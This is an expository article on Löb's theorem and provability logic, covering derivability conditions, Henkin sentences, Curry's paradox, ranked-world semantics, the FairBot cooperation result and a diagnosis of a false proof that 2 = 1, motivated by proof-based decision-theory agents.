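# Löb's theorem and reasoning from assumed actions in proof-based agents

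## Proof, truth and consistency in arithmetic

Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. If the system proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true" for some sentence φ, then it also proves φ. The theorem matters in decision theory because of proof-based agents, which are idealised programs with access to their own source code and their environment's. A proof-based agent searches for proofs of statements such as "if I take this action, I get this utility", where utility is a number that measures how good the outcome is. It then takes the action with the highest utility it has proved.

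A proof-based agent has to reason from assumed actions, most of which it will never take. This causes problems when a proof that an action ends badly exists only because the agent would avoid the action on finding such a proof. The most extreme case is the Troll Bridge problem, where the agent's proof system is consistent but proves that if the agent crosses a bridge, the system is inconsistent. Explaining this requires some elementary logic, mostly the meaning of "if" and the difference between consistency and truth.

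### Peano arithmetic

Nearly all of this work uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes a formal system as a set of axioms and rules of inference for which a mechanical procedure can decide whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The notation PA ⊢ φ, read "PA proves φ", means only that such a list exists with φ as its last line.

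PA's language has a symbol for zero, a symbol S for "the next number after", signs for addition, multiplication and equality, and the usual logical vocabulary. The numeral for 2 is SS0. A few axioms define how these symbols behave, including two for addition, x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). These two imply that 2 + 1 = 3, since SS0 + S0 equals S(SS0 + 0), which equals SSS0. PA also has an induction axiom for every formula φ(x): if φ holds of 0, and holds of Sx whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number.

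A sentence of this language is true if it holds of the ordinary natural numbers. The axioms are all true. The Open Logic Project's *Incompleteness* explains why induction is true. If 0 has a property, and whenever a number has it the next one does too, then 1 has it, so 2 has it, and so on. The inference rules preserve truth, so every theorem of PA is true. But by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, some true sentences of arithmetic have no proof in PA.

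### How arithmetic comes to be about proofs

Nothing in PA's vocabulary refers to formulas or proofs, so Kurt Gödel gave them numbers. In the scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the equality sign has the number 5, so the formula "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. These numbers become the exponents of the first three primes, and the formula's code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every number factors into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the formula from its code. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a code too.

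A computer can check whether the number x codes a PA proof of the formula with code y, and PA has a formula, Prf(x, y), that expresses this relation. The formula "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)" then expresses provability. For a particular sentence φ, it is abbreviated □φ, which means that some number codes a PA proof of φ. If ⊥ is a fixed contradiction such as 1 = 2, then □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent. Its negation, ¬□⊥, means that PA is consistent and is usually called Con(PA).

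Arithmetic can describe computer programs in the same way. A run of a program is a sequence of machine states, and a single number can code the whole sequence. "Program P halts with output 7" then means that some number codes a complete run of P, from the starting state to a final state with output 7. If P does halt with output 7, some number r codes that run. Checking that r codes such a run takes finitely many sums, products and comparisons, each as elementary as 2 + 1 = 3 above, and PA proves every one of them. PA therefore proves that r codes such a run, and so that some number does. Whenever a program halts with a certain output, then, PA proves that it does.

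Logicians call sentences of the form "there is a number with this checkable property" Σ1 sentences. Heck (2022), in *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems*, shows that every true Σ1 sentence has a proof even in Robinson arithmetic, which lacks induction and cannot prove that every number differs from its successor. PA contains Robinson arithmetic, so it also proves every true Σ1 sentence. The result does not extend to negations of Σ1 sentences. If a program P never halts, there is no finite run to copy into a proof, and the true sentence "P does not halt" may be unprovable.

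□φ is itself a statement of this kind. Imagine a program that goes through all possible proofs in order and halts when it reaches a proof of φ; □φ is true exactly when that program halts. This is most of what one needs in order to understand three facts about □ that Martin Löb isolated in the 1950s, and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives in this order:

1. If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
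2. PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

These are the derivability conditions. The first, called necessitation, means that when φ has a proof, PA also proves that φ has a proof. This holds because □φ is then a true Σ1 sentence, and PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, just as it proves that any halting program halts. The second means PA proves that if φ → ψ and φ both have proofs, so does ψ. A proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ when ψ is added as the last line.

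The third condition puts the "if" of the first inside the system, so PA itself proves that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable. Proving this condition requires carrying out within arithmetic the argument that true Σ1 sentences are provable. *The Σ_1 Provability Logic of HA* (2014) notes that this argument needs only a small part of arithmetic, with induction restricted to Σ1 formulas. PA therefore proves σ → □σ for every Σ1 sentence σ. Since □φ is always Σ1, the third condition is a special case, as *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) points out.

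The conditional φ → □φ is false for some sentences φ. For example, Con(PA) is true, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA does not prove it, so "if Con(PA), then PA proves Con(PA)" is false. Necessitation therefore allows inferring □φ only when φ is a theorem, not when φ is merely assumed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly restricts the rule to derivations without assumptions. The converse, □φ → φ, is true for every φ, but by Löb's theorem PA proves it only when PA proves φ.

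### Consistent but wrong

A system is consistent if there is no sentence A for which it proves both A and ¬A. It is sound if it proves only true sentences. Every sound system is consistent, since A and ¬A cannot both be true. An inconsistent system is useless because it proves every sentence. If it proves both A and ¬A, then for any sentence B it can derive "A or B" from A, and then derive B from "A or B" and ¬A.

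A consistent system need not be sound, however. One example is PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA), "PA is inconsistent". If this enlarged system were inconsistent, PA could derive a contradiction from ¬Con(PA), and so would prove Con(PA). By Gödel's second theorem, PA has no such proof. The enlarged system is therefore consistent, but it proves the false statement that some number codes a PA proof of 1 = 2.

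The enlarged system proves that some number codes a proof of 1 = 2. For each particular number 0, 1, 2 and so on, it also proves that this number does not code such a proof, because that can be checked by calculation. No contradiction follows, since a single proof is finite and can rule out only finitely many numbers one by one. Proving that a proof of a contradiction exists is therefore different from proving a contradiction. PA itself is sound, so it does not prove □⊥, but it does prove many conditionals with □⊥ as the antecedent. Understanding those requires looking at what a conditional means.

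### Conditionals and assumptions

The arrow in A → B stands for material implication, so A → B is false only when A is true and B is false. If A is false, the conditional is true whatever B is. For example, "if 2 + 2 = 5, then 7 is even" and "if 2 + 2 = 5, then 7 is odd" are both true. The arrow does not mean that A causes B, or that B would hold in an altered situation where A held. Similarly, if PA proves ¬A, it proves A → B for every B, by the argument that showed that an inconsistent system proves everything.

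Mathematicians usually establish a conditional by assuming its first half. The deduction theorem justifies the practice:

If PA + A ⊢ B, then PA ⊢ A → B.

Here PA + A is PA with the sentence A as an extra axiom. The reason is almost mechanical. Take the proof of B in PA + A and write "A →" in front of each line. The line A turns into A → A, which is a logical truth. An axiom C of PA turns into A → C, which follows from C. Where the old proof went from C and C → D to D, the new one goes from A → C and A → (C → D) to A → D, again by plain logic. Other purely logical steps carry over in a similar way. With some filling in between the lines, the result is a proof in PA alone whose last line is A → B. Logicians call this last move discharging the assumption. (It applies to ordinary logical steps, and a famous false proof that 2 = 1 comes from forgetting this.)

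A small example uses two assumptions, one inside the other.

1. Suppose A.
2. Suppose also ¬A.
3. Lines 1 and 2 together give ⊥, a contradiction.
4. Discharge the second assumption: ¬A → ⊥, which is another way to write ¬¬A.
5. Discharge the first assumption: A → ¬¬A.

The contradiction in line 3 follows from PA with both A and ¬A added as assumptions. These contradict each other, so line 3 does not show a problem with PA itself. Both assumptions have been discharged by line 5.

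Suppose PA proves both A → B and A → ¬B. Assuming A then gives the contradiction B and ¬B, and discharging the assumption gives A → ⊥, which is ¬A. Every school proof by contradiction works this way. PA would be inconsistent only if it also proved A.

### Programs as sentences

All of this applies directly to agents once they are programs. *A model of UDT without proof limits* (UDT is updateless decision theory, the line of research to which these agents belong) starts from an environment U that runs an agent A as a part of itself and returns a utility:

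```
def U():
  if A() == 1:
    return 5
  else:
    return 10
```

Neither program takes any input, so each has a single fixed result. "A() = 1" abbreviates the Σ1 sentence that A has a complete run with output 1, and "U() = 10" is defined likewise. PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 5, since any run of U in which the call to A returns 1 then returns 5. If the possible actions are 1 and 2, PA also proves A() = 2 → U() = 10. Neither proof uses A's code. The earlier *What a reduction of “could” could look like* makes the same point with Newcomb's problem, in which a box holds 1,000,000 unless the agent also takes a second box containing 1,000. The environment's code alone is enough to prove that taking one box implies a payoff of 1,000,000 and that taking both implies 1,000.

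The agent's code has to refer to the code of U, which contains the agent. It can do this without containing a copy of itself, because Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can be written to reconstruct its own source code and then work with it as data. The diagonal lemma is the counterpart for sentences. For any formula F(x), there is a sentence D such that PA proves D ↔ F(⌜D⌝), where ⌜D⌝ is the code number of D. In other words, D is true if and only if its own code number has the property F.

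*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines agents as formulas of arithmetic. Each formula has one free variable, and the opponent's code number replaces it. The agent cooperates if the resulting sentence is true and defects if it is false. One of the simplest agents is DefectBot, which defects against everyone. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but it does not prove that there is no PA proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent PA would also prove that DefectBot cooperates, so ruling out such a proof would require proving Con(PA). Proving not-φ in PA is therefore different from proving in PA that φ is unprovable, even for an agent as predictable as DefectBot.

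Suppose the agent A returns 2. Its run is finite, so PA proves A() = 2 and hence ¬(A() = 1). It follows that PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 100, although 100 appears nowhere in the code of U. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives a similar example, in which the action that the agent did not take would have made Santa appear. PA still proves A() = 1 → U() = 5, and since U has only one output, the two conditionals together yield ¬(A() = 1), which is true. The agent does not find this particular proof while deciding, because a proof that copies out its entire run is too long to reach within that run. This does not rule out the agent finding a shorter proof that does not go through the run step by step.

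## Henkin's question and Löb's answer

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem uses a sentence G that amounts to "I am not provable". The diagonal lemma gives a G for which PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, then G would be false, and a sound theory has no false theorems. So PA does not prove G, which makes G true.

In 1952 the American logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite sentence, which amounts to "I am provable". This sentence, H, satisfies PA ⊢ H ↔ □H. He asked whether PA proves H or whether H is independent, meaning that PA proves neither H nor ¬H. Both answers look possible, because H is true if PA proves it and false if PA does not, and we expect PA to prove only true sentences.

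Henkin did not ask whether PA proves ¬H. In *The Henkin Sentence*, Halbach and Visser suggest that he had probably seen why it cannot. If PA proved ¬H, it would also prove ¬□H, the statement that H has no proof. As with DefectBot, that would amount to a proof of Con(PA), which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

The logician Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula expresses provability. He required only that PA prove P(n) exactly when n is the code of a theorem. Henkin suggested simple formulas that meet this requirement but give opposite answers. One is "x = t or x is provable", where t is the code of the sentence that results from putting t for x. That sentence has "t = t" as an alternative, so PA proves it. Another is "x ≠ t and x is provable", with t chosen in the same way. The resulting sentence requires "t ≠ t", so PA refutes it. Both formulas still pick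 out exactly the theorems of PA, because the first adds only a sentence that is already a theorem and the second excludes only a sentence that is not one.

In a review of Kreisel's paper, Henkin objected that "provable or equal to t" is a different proposition from "provable", even if both are true of the same numbers. The question therefore remained open for the ordinary formula □.

Martin Löb settled it. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, did not try to say what it is for a formula to express provability. He listed conditions that □ satisfies, which later authors reduced to the three derivability conditions, and showed that they are enough to prove the following theorem:

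If PA ⊢ □C → C, then PA ⊢ C.

H ↔ □H implies □H → H, so PA proves H by Löb's theorem. Every such sentence is therefore provable, which answers Henkin's question. Löb's original draft covered only Henkin's sentence, and the journal's referee suggested the general version. Halbach and Visser report that Henkin later confirmed he was the referee.

The general version is more surprising than the answer to Henkin's question, because PA proves a true conditional □C → C only in the trivial case where C is already a theorem. For example, PA does not prove "if PA proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2".

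### The proof

The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if I am provable, then C". Suppose L has a proof. Then PA proves □L → C, because L is equivalent to it. PA also proves □L, since whatever is provable is provably provable. Together these give a proof of C. PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves that if L is provable, C is too. The full proof follows.

1. PA ⊢ □C → C. This is the hypothesis of the theorem.
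2. PA ⊢ L ↔ (□L → C), by the diagonal lemma.
3. PA ⊢ L → (□L → C), which is half of line 2.
4. PA ⊢ □(L → (□L → C)), by **necessitation** (condition 1) from line 3.
5. PA ⊢ □L → □(□L → C), by condition 2 from line 4.
6. PA ⊢ □(□L → C) → (□□L → □C), by condition 2.
7. PA ⊢ □L → (□□L → □C), from lines 5 and 6.
8. PA ⊢ □L → □□L, by condition 3.
9. PA ⊢ □L → □C, from lines 7 and 8.
10. PA ⊢ □L → C, from lines 9 and 1.
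11. PA ⊢ L, from line 10 and the other half of line 2.
12. PA ⊢ □L, by **necessitation** from line 11.
13. PA ⊢ C, from lines 10 and 12.

Lines 2 to 9 hold for every sentence C, true or false. The hypothesis that □C → C is a theorem enters only at line 10, and the proof of L at line 11 depends on it. Line 12 then applies necessitation to L, which is allowed only for theorems, and L is a theorem only because □C → C is one. If □C → C were just an assumption, L would hold under that assumption, and no rule would then derive □L. Löb's theorem therefore does not give the conditional (□C → C) → C. The false proof that 2 = 1 uses this conditional as if the theorem gave it.

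The proof uses no facts about □ except the three conditions and the existence of L. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) notes that the theorem also holds when □ stands for something else, such as knowledge, if similar conditions hold. The conditions fail for some formulas that pick out the theorems of PA. Halbach and Visser point out that the formula "x ≠ t and x is provable" violates condition 2, which allows its Henkin sentence to be refutable.

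### Henkin sentences in programs

A Henkin sentence can describe what a program does. Barasz and colleagues define FairBot, a program for a game in which two players can read each other's source code and each either cooperates or defects. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Let H be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By the definition of FairBot, H is true exactly when PA proves H. So PA proves H by Löb's theorem, and the two copies cooperate.

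The argument also works when the programs are different. Suppose A means "the first player cooperates", B means "the second player cooperates", and PA proves □A → B and □B → A. A proof of A ∧ B yields proofs of both A and B, so PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and therefore PA proves A ∧ B by Löb's theorem. The players can even use proof systems that contradict each other. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA + ¬Con(PA) still cooperates with one that searches in PA + Con(PA), because the argument can be carried out in PA and both systems contain PA.

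H has a proof because FairBot would cooperate if it found one. If FairBot did not search for proofs, nothing about its game would have settled H.

A theory can prove a Henkin sentence that is false. *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) warns against inferring the truth of a Henkin sentence from its provability alone. For example, the unsound theory T = PA + ¬Con(PA) proves □⊥, which is its extra axiom. By necessitation, T also proves that T proves □⊥. So T proves that □⊥ is equivalent to its own provability in T, which makes □⊥ a Henkin sentence for T. T proves this sentence, but it is false. In FairBot's case, H is true because PA is sound.

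### Curry's paradox

Löb's paper ends with a paradox in ordinary language that uses the same construction and is a version of one Haskell Curry published in 1942. Let A be any sentence, such as "Julius Caesar was a frog", and let K be the sentence "if K is true, then A".

1. Suppose that K is true.
2. Then things are as K describes: if K is true, then A.
3. Lines 1 and 2 give A.
4. Discharge the assumption: if K is true, then A.
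5. Line 4 is K itself, so K is true.
6. Lines 4 and 5 give A.

This argument would prove every sentence, so it must contain an error. K is L with "true" in place of "provable", but Löb's argument is a valid proof.

The difference is at line 2 of Curry's argument, which goes from "K is true" to K. Löb's proof avoids the corresponding step, from □L to L, because PA does not in general prove □L → L. From □L it derives only that □L → C is *provable*, and it continues with statements about what is provable until it reaches □C at line 9. Going from □C to C then requires the hypothesis that PA proves □C → C. Without it, the proof stops at □L → □C, which is harmless. Löb's argument therefore doesn't prove every sentence, as Curry's does, but it would if PA proved □C → C for every C.

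Curry's argument also shows that arithmetic has no formula for truth. Suppose there were a formula T(x) for which PA proved T(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ. The diagonal lemma would then provide K, and the six lines above would become a PA proof of 1 = 2.

The usual view is therefore that Löb's proof is correct and that Curry's unrestricted principle about truth is at fault. The philosopher Graham Priest disputes this in Inference (2021). He argues that since every instance of □C → C is true, a good axiom system for arithmetic should prove them all. If so, some rule in Löb's proof must be rejected, and he prefers to reject modus ponens, the inference from A and A → B to B. Some systems without modus ponens prove every arithmetical truth and every instance of □C → C. They also prove both G and ¬G, but in their logic a contradiction does not imply every sentence. Nobody knows whether they prove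 Henkin's sentence.

Priest's proposal replaces classical arithmetic but does not show that Löb's proof about PA is mistaken. One can also keep classical logic and add every instance of □C → C to PA as an axiom. The resulting theory is sound and stronger than PA, but it has its own provability formula, to which Löb's theorem also applies.

### The internal form and the logic GL

PA can also prove a version of Löb's theorem:

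PA ⊢ □(□C → C) → □C.

PA proves that if □C → C is provable, then C is provable. Halbach and Visser derive this internal form of Löb's theorem by applying the theorem to the form itself. Let P be the sentence □(□C → C) → □C, and reason in PA.

1. Suppose □P.
2. Suppose also □(□C → C).
3. Condition 3 and line 2 give □□(□C → C).
4. Condition 2, with lines 1 and 3, gives □□C.
5. Condition 2, with lines 2 and 4, gives □C.
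6. Discharge the second assumption: □(□C → C) → □C, which is P.
7. Discharge the first assumption: □P → P.

This derivation never applies necessitation to an assumption. Line 3 uses condition 3, a conditional that can be used under an assumption because PA proves it. Since PA proves □P → P, Löb's theorem gives PA ⊢ P.

The internal form is the characteristic axiom of Gödel–Löb logic, or GL. GL has letters p, q and so on for arbitrary sentences, the usual connectives, ⊥ and □. Its axioms are:

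- all tautologies of propositional logic;
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B), which is condition 2;
- □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's axiom.

GL's rules are modus ponens and necessitation, which goes from a theorem A to □A. GL can derive condition 3, so it does not need it as an axiom. Let D be A ∧ □A. If A holds, then □D → D holds, since □D implies □A. So □A implies □(□D → D). Löb's axiom then gives □D, which implies □□A, so □A implies □□A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Löb's axiom first appeared in print as a modal principle in a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not deal with arithmetic.

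If GL proves a formula, PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences. One can therefore work in GL without thinking about code numbers.

### Gödel's second theorem

Let C be ⊥ in Löb's theorem. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is another way to write ¬□⊥, which is Con(PA), so the theorem becomes the statement that if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves ⊥. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Löb's proof does not use Gödel's theorem, so a teacher can present Löb's theorem first, as *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) points out. Löb's axiom with ⊥ for A gives the same result inside PA, so PA proves that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove its consistency.

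The derivation also works in the other direction. Suppose PA ⊢ □C → C. Then PA + ¬C proves ¬□C, since it has ¬C as an axiom. By the deduction theorem, "PA does not prove C" amounts to "PA + ¬C is consistent". So PA + ¬C proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. Therefore PA proves C. In this sense, Löb's theorem for a sentence C is Gödel's second theorem for PA + ¬C.

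The theorem depends on how one expresses provability. A well-known alternative is Rosser provability, which requires a proof of φ and no earlier proof of ¬φ. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) explains that in a consistent theory the Rosser-provable sentences are exactly the theorems. But even Robinson arithmetic proves that 0 = 1 is not Rosser-provable in it. Gödel's and Löb's theorems fail for Rosser provability because it does not satisfy condition 2.

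### A consistent theory that proves □⊥

PA + □⊥ is consistent if PA is, because PA does not prove ¬□⊥. By the completeness theorem, every consistent first-order theory has a model, a structure in which all its axioms are true. Some structure therefore satisfies all the axioms of PA and also "some number codes a PA proof of 1 = 2". Gödel was the first to prove the completeness theorem, and Henkin found a new proof 18 years later, as he recalls in *The Discovery of My Completeness Proofs* (1996).

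This structure contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, but none of these codes such a proof, because PA proves of each one that it does not. The structure must also contain elements larger than all the ordinary numbers, which logicians call nonstandard numbers. One of them satisfies the formula for "x codes a proof of ⊥". It does not code a proof in the ordinary sense, because a proof is a finite list and only ordinary numbers code finite lists. The sentence □⊥ is true in the structure because its quantifier "there is a number" ranges over more than the natural numbers.

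Visser (2026), in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*, shows what such a "proof" looks like in a simpler case. The example is a toy proof system whose only axiom is ⊥ → ⊥ and whose only rule is modus ponens. The system is plainly consistent, but PA⁻, a weak theory of addition, multiplication and order without induction, has a model in which it "proves" ⊥. The proof begins with infinitely many lines that read ⊥ → ⊥ and ends with infinitely many lines that read ⊥, with no first ⊥ among them. Every line passes the check, because each ⊥ follows by modus ponens from ⊥ → ⊥ and an earlier ⊥.

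Induction rules out this trick, since it implies that if any line is ⊥, there is a first such line. The nonstandard proofs in models of PA + □⊥ are more complicated, and Visser says no one can really visualise them, even for theories much weaker than PA. PA proves the consistency of every finite set of its own axioms, so these "proofs" must also use axioms with nonstandard codes, which no one could write down.

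### Ranked worlds

There is a simple way to calculate which sentences about provability PA proves. Imagine a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The number of a world is its rank. Each sentence is true or false at each world according to three rules:

- ⊥ is false at every world.
- The connectives work as usual within each world. For example, A → B is false at a world only if A is true there and B is false there.
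- □A is true at a world if A is true at every world of lower rank.

World 0 has no worlds below it, so □A is true there for every A, including ⊥. At every higher world, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at world 0. □□⊥ is true at a world when □⊥ is true at all lower worlds, so it is true at worlds 0 and 1 and false from world 2 on. Each further box makes the formula true at one more world.

| Sentence | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 and above |
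|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |
| ¬□⊥, or Con(PA) | false | true | true | true |
| □¬□⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ → □⊥ | true | false | true | true |
| ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥ | true | true | true | true |

For sentences built only from ⊥, □ and connectives, the table can be read in two ways:

- PA proves the sentence if and only if it is true at every rank.
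- The sentence is true of the natural numbers if and only if it is true at all high enough ranks.

Con(PA) is false at rank 0 and true from rank 1 on, so it is true but unprovable. □□⊥ → □⊥ is also true but unprovable, since it fails only at rank 1. The formula in the last row, which is true at every rank, is Gödel's second theorem as a theorem of PA. The world at rank 0 corresponds to the models of PA + □⊥, where PA appears to be inconsistent.

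Löb's axiom is true throughout the chain because one cannot go down in rank forever. Suppose that □(□A → A) is true at some world but A is false at a lower one. Then there is a lowest world at which A is false. A is true at every world below it, so □A is true at this lowest world. The formula □A → A is also true there, because the world is below the one where □(□A → A) is true. So A is true there, which is a contradiction.

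The connection with arithmetic comes from a normal form. *On the share of closed IL formulas which are also in GL* (2013) states that every formula of GL without propositional letters is equivalent to a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, using only ordinary connectives. All of these are false of the natural numbers. PA does not prove ⊥, so □⊥ is false. Since PA is sound, it does not prove □⊥ either, so □□⊥ is false, and so on. At a high enough rank, all those that occur in a given sentence's normal form are also false, so the sentence has the same truth value there as it has for the numbers.

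PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true at every rank. PA proves ⊥ → □⊥, □⊥ → □□⊥ and so on. If a sentence is true at every rank, its normal form follows from these conditionals by ordinary logic, so PA proves it. Conversely, suppose a sentence φ is false at rank 1. Rank 1 is the only rank at which □□⊥ is true and □⊥ is false, so PA proves (□□⊥ ∧ ¬□⊥) → ¬φ. If PA also proved φ, it would prove □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove □⊥, which is impossible because PA is sound. The argument for other ranks is the same with a different number of boxes.

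*Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations* (2020) gives the result for a large class of theories besides PA. GL's models can branch like trees, but whether a sentence without letters is true at a world depends only on the world's height in the tree, so a single chain is enough. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) includes a formal, computer-readable statement that GL and GL.3, the logic of such chains, agree on all sentences without letters.

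Formulas with letters do need the branching. For example, □(□p → q) ∨ □((q ∧ □q) → p) is true at every rank of the chain whatever p and q are, but it is not a theorem of GL.

### Calculating with self-reference

Ranked worlds also work for a self-referential sentence, as long as it refers to itself only inside a box. Its truth value at a world then depends on its values at lower worlds, so one can fill in the table from left to right.

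Henkin's sentence satisfies H ↔ □H. At rank 0, □H is true, so H is true. At rank 1, H is true at every lower world, so □H and H are true. The same reasoning shows that H is true at every rank, and PA proves it. Gödel's sentence satisfies G ↔ ¬□G. At rank 0, □G is true, so G is false. From rank 1 on, □G is false because G is false at rank 0, so G is true. These values match the row for ¬□⊥ in the table, so G is equivalent to Con(PA).

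The sentence L in Löb's proof satisfies L ↔ (□L → C). Let C be □⊥. At rank 0, C is true, so L is true. At rank 1, □L is true and C is false, so L is false. From rank 2 on, □L is false, so L is true. These values match the row for □□⊥ → □⊥, which is □C → C. For any C, L is equivalent to □C → C, the hypothesis of Löb's theorem.

Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the general fact, which is the fixed-point theorem. Let A(p) be a formula of GL in which every p is inside a box. Then there is a formula B that does not contain p, and has no letters that are not already in A(p), such that

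GL ⊢ B ↔ A(B).

B is also unique, in that GL proves any two such formulas equivalent. Barasz and colleagues give the arithmetical version, in which PA proves two sentences equivalent if it proves that they satisfy the same equation of this kind. How a self-referential sentence is constructed therefore does not affect whether it is provable. Barasz and colleagues use this to work out what programs like FairBot do against each other, and two of them wrote a computer program that checks the results.

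The condition that p be inside a box is necessary. Without it, the equation could be p ↔ ¬p, which has no solution at any world, or p ↔ p, which every formula satisfies.

In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences. A program can decide whether a formula is a theorem of GL, although no program can do this for PA. If GL does not prove a formula with letters, PA fails to prove at least one arithmetical instance of it but may prove others. For example, GL does not prove □p → p, but PA proves □p → p whenever p is a theorem of PA.

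## A false proof that 2 = 1

Löb's theorem and the deduction theorem together seem to prove that 2 = 1. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky posed this as a puzzle in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2008), a blog post that presents a ten-step proof of Löb's theorem as a cartoon.

1. By Löb's theorem, whenever we have □C → C, we can prove C.
2. By the deduction theorem, (□C → C) → C, for every sentence C.
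3. By ordinary logic, (X → Y) → Y implies ¬X → Y. So ¬□C → C. In other words, every sentence without a proof is true.
4. There is no proof that 2 = 1.
5. Therefore 2 = 1.

Each line looks like something a mathematician might write. Line 3 is logically correct, though it is the oddest, and one reader wondered whether it would also turn "smoke implies fire, therefore fire" into "no smoke means fire". If X is false, X → Y is true, so (X → Y) → Y gives Y.

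Other readers correctly objected to line 4, since PA cannot prove its own consistency and therefore cannot prove that 2 = 1 has no proof. But the argument has already gone wrong by line 3. PA proves neither Con(PA) nor ¬Con(PA), so line 3 would make both true.

The mistake is in line 2. Deriving it from the deduction theorem would require PA + (□C → C) ⊢ C, which Löb's theorem does not give. Löb's theorem applies when PA proves □C → C, but here □C → C is only assumed. The phrase "whenever we have □C → C" in line 1 could mean either that PA proves it or that we assume it.

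The case where C is 2 = 1 shows the difference. Then □C → C is equivalent to Con(PA), which is true but not a theorem of PA. PA + Con(PA) is sound, so it does not prove 2 = 1.

### The line that fails

Yudkowsky wanted a more exact answer that identified where Löb's proof fails when we add □C → C to PA. Every line of the proof has the form "PA proves ...". If every line still held with the enlarged theory in place of PA, we could arrive at C, so at least one line must fail.

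Let S be the assumption □C → C, which we use in place of the hypothesis in the thirteen-line proof from the previous section. Lines 2 to 9 do not use S, so they are still theorems of PA, and lines 10 and 11 follow with the help of S. The proof fails at line 12, □L, because necessitation requires PA ⊢ L and we only have PA + S ⊢ L. The sentence □L still means that L has a proof in PA alone, but our proof of L used S. Commenters Douglas Knight and Larry D'Anna identified the corresponding line in the cartoon, step 8. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky's Löb's theorem puzzle*, IssaRice repeats the proof in PA + S up to step 8 and finds no justification for that step.

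Changing the meaning of □ to "PA + S proves" does not help. Line 12 would then be valid, but line 10 would fail because it requires "if PA + S proves C, then C", and S only provides "if PA proves C, then C".

*Löb's Lemma*, a blog post about a shorter proof of Löb's theorem, illustrates the gap with Con(PA). PA + Con(PA) proves Con(PA), which is one of its axioms, but does not prove □Con(PA).

The argument up to line 11 still proves something. Discharging S gives PA ⊢ S → L. This is a theorem, so necessitation gives PA ⊢ □(S → L), and condition 2 gives PA ⊢ □S → □L. Together with line 9, □L → □C, this yields PA ⊢ □S → □C, which is the internal form of Löb's theorem. There are therefore three similar statements, of which only two are correct:

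| Name | Statement | Holds for every C? |
|---|---|---|
| Löb's theorem | If PA ⊢ □C → C, then PA ⊢ C | yes |
| Internal form | PA ⊢ □(□C → C) → □C | yes |
| Invalid form | PA ⊢ (□C → C) → C | no |

Deleting the outer boxes from the internal form gives the invalid form, (□C → C) → C. By propositional logic, this is equivalent to "□C or C". Since PA is sound, "□C or C" is true exactly when C is true.

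The invalid form is wrong only as a general rule. PA proves some instances of it, even for sentences C that PA does not prove, such as Con(PA). If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including Con(PA). PA can prove this conditional, so it proves "□Con(PA) or Con(PA)".

### Necessitation in modal logic

The same mistake is common in modal logic, where □ can also stand for necessity or knowledge. *Some Common Mistakes in the Teaching and Textbooks of Modal Logic* (2020) describes it as treating necessitation like modus ponens. For example, we might assume that it is raining, apply necessitation to get "it is necessarily raining", and discharge the assumption to conclude that if it is raining, it is necessarily raining. The same reasoning would make every truth necessary.

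Some logicians have concluded from such examples that the deduction theorem fails in modal logic. In *Does the deduction theorem fail for modal logic?*, Hakli and Negri (2010) argue that the fault is in the necessitation rule. They compare it to the rule for inferring "A(x) for all x" from A(x). If we have assumed that x is even, we cannot conclude that every number is even. Necessitation must similarly be restricted to formulas that do not depend on assumptions, and the deduction theorem then holds in its usual form. *Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (2025), which describes a library of computer-checked proofs, includes the same restriction in its definition of a derivation.

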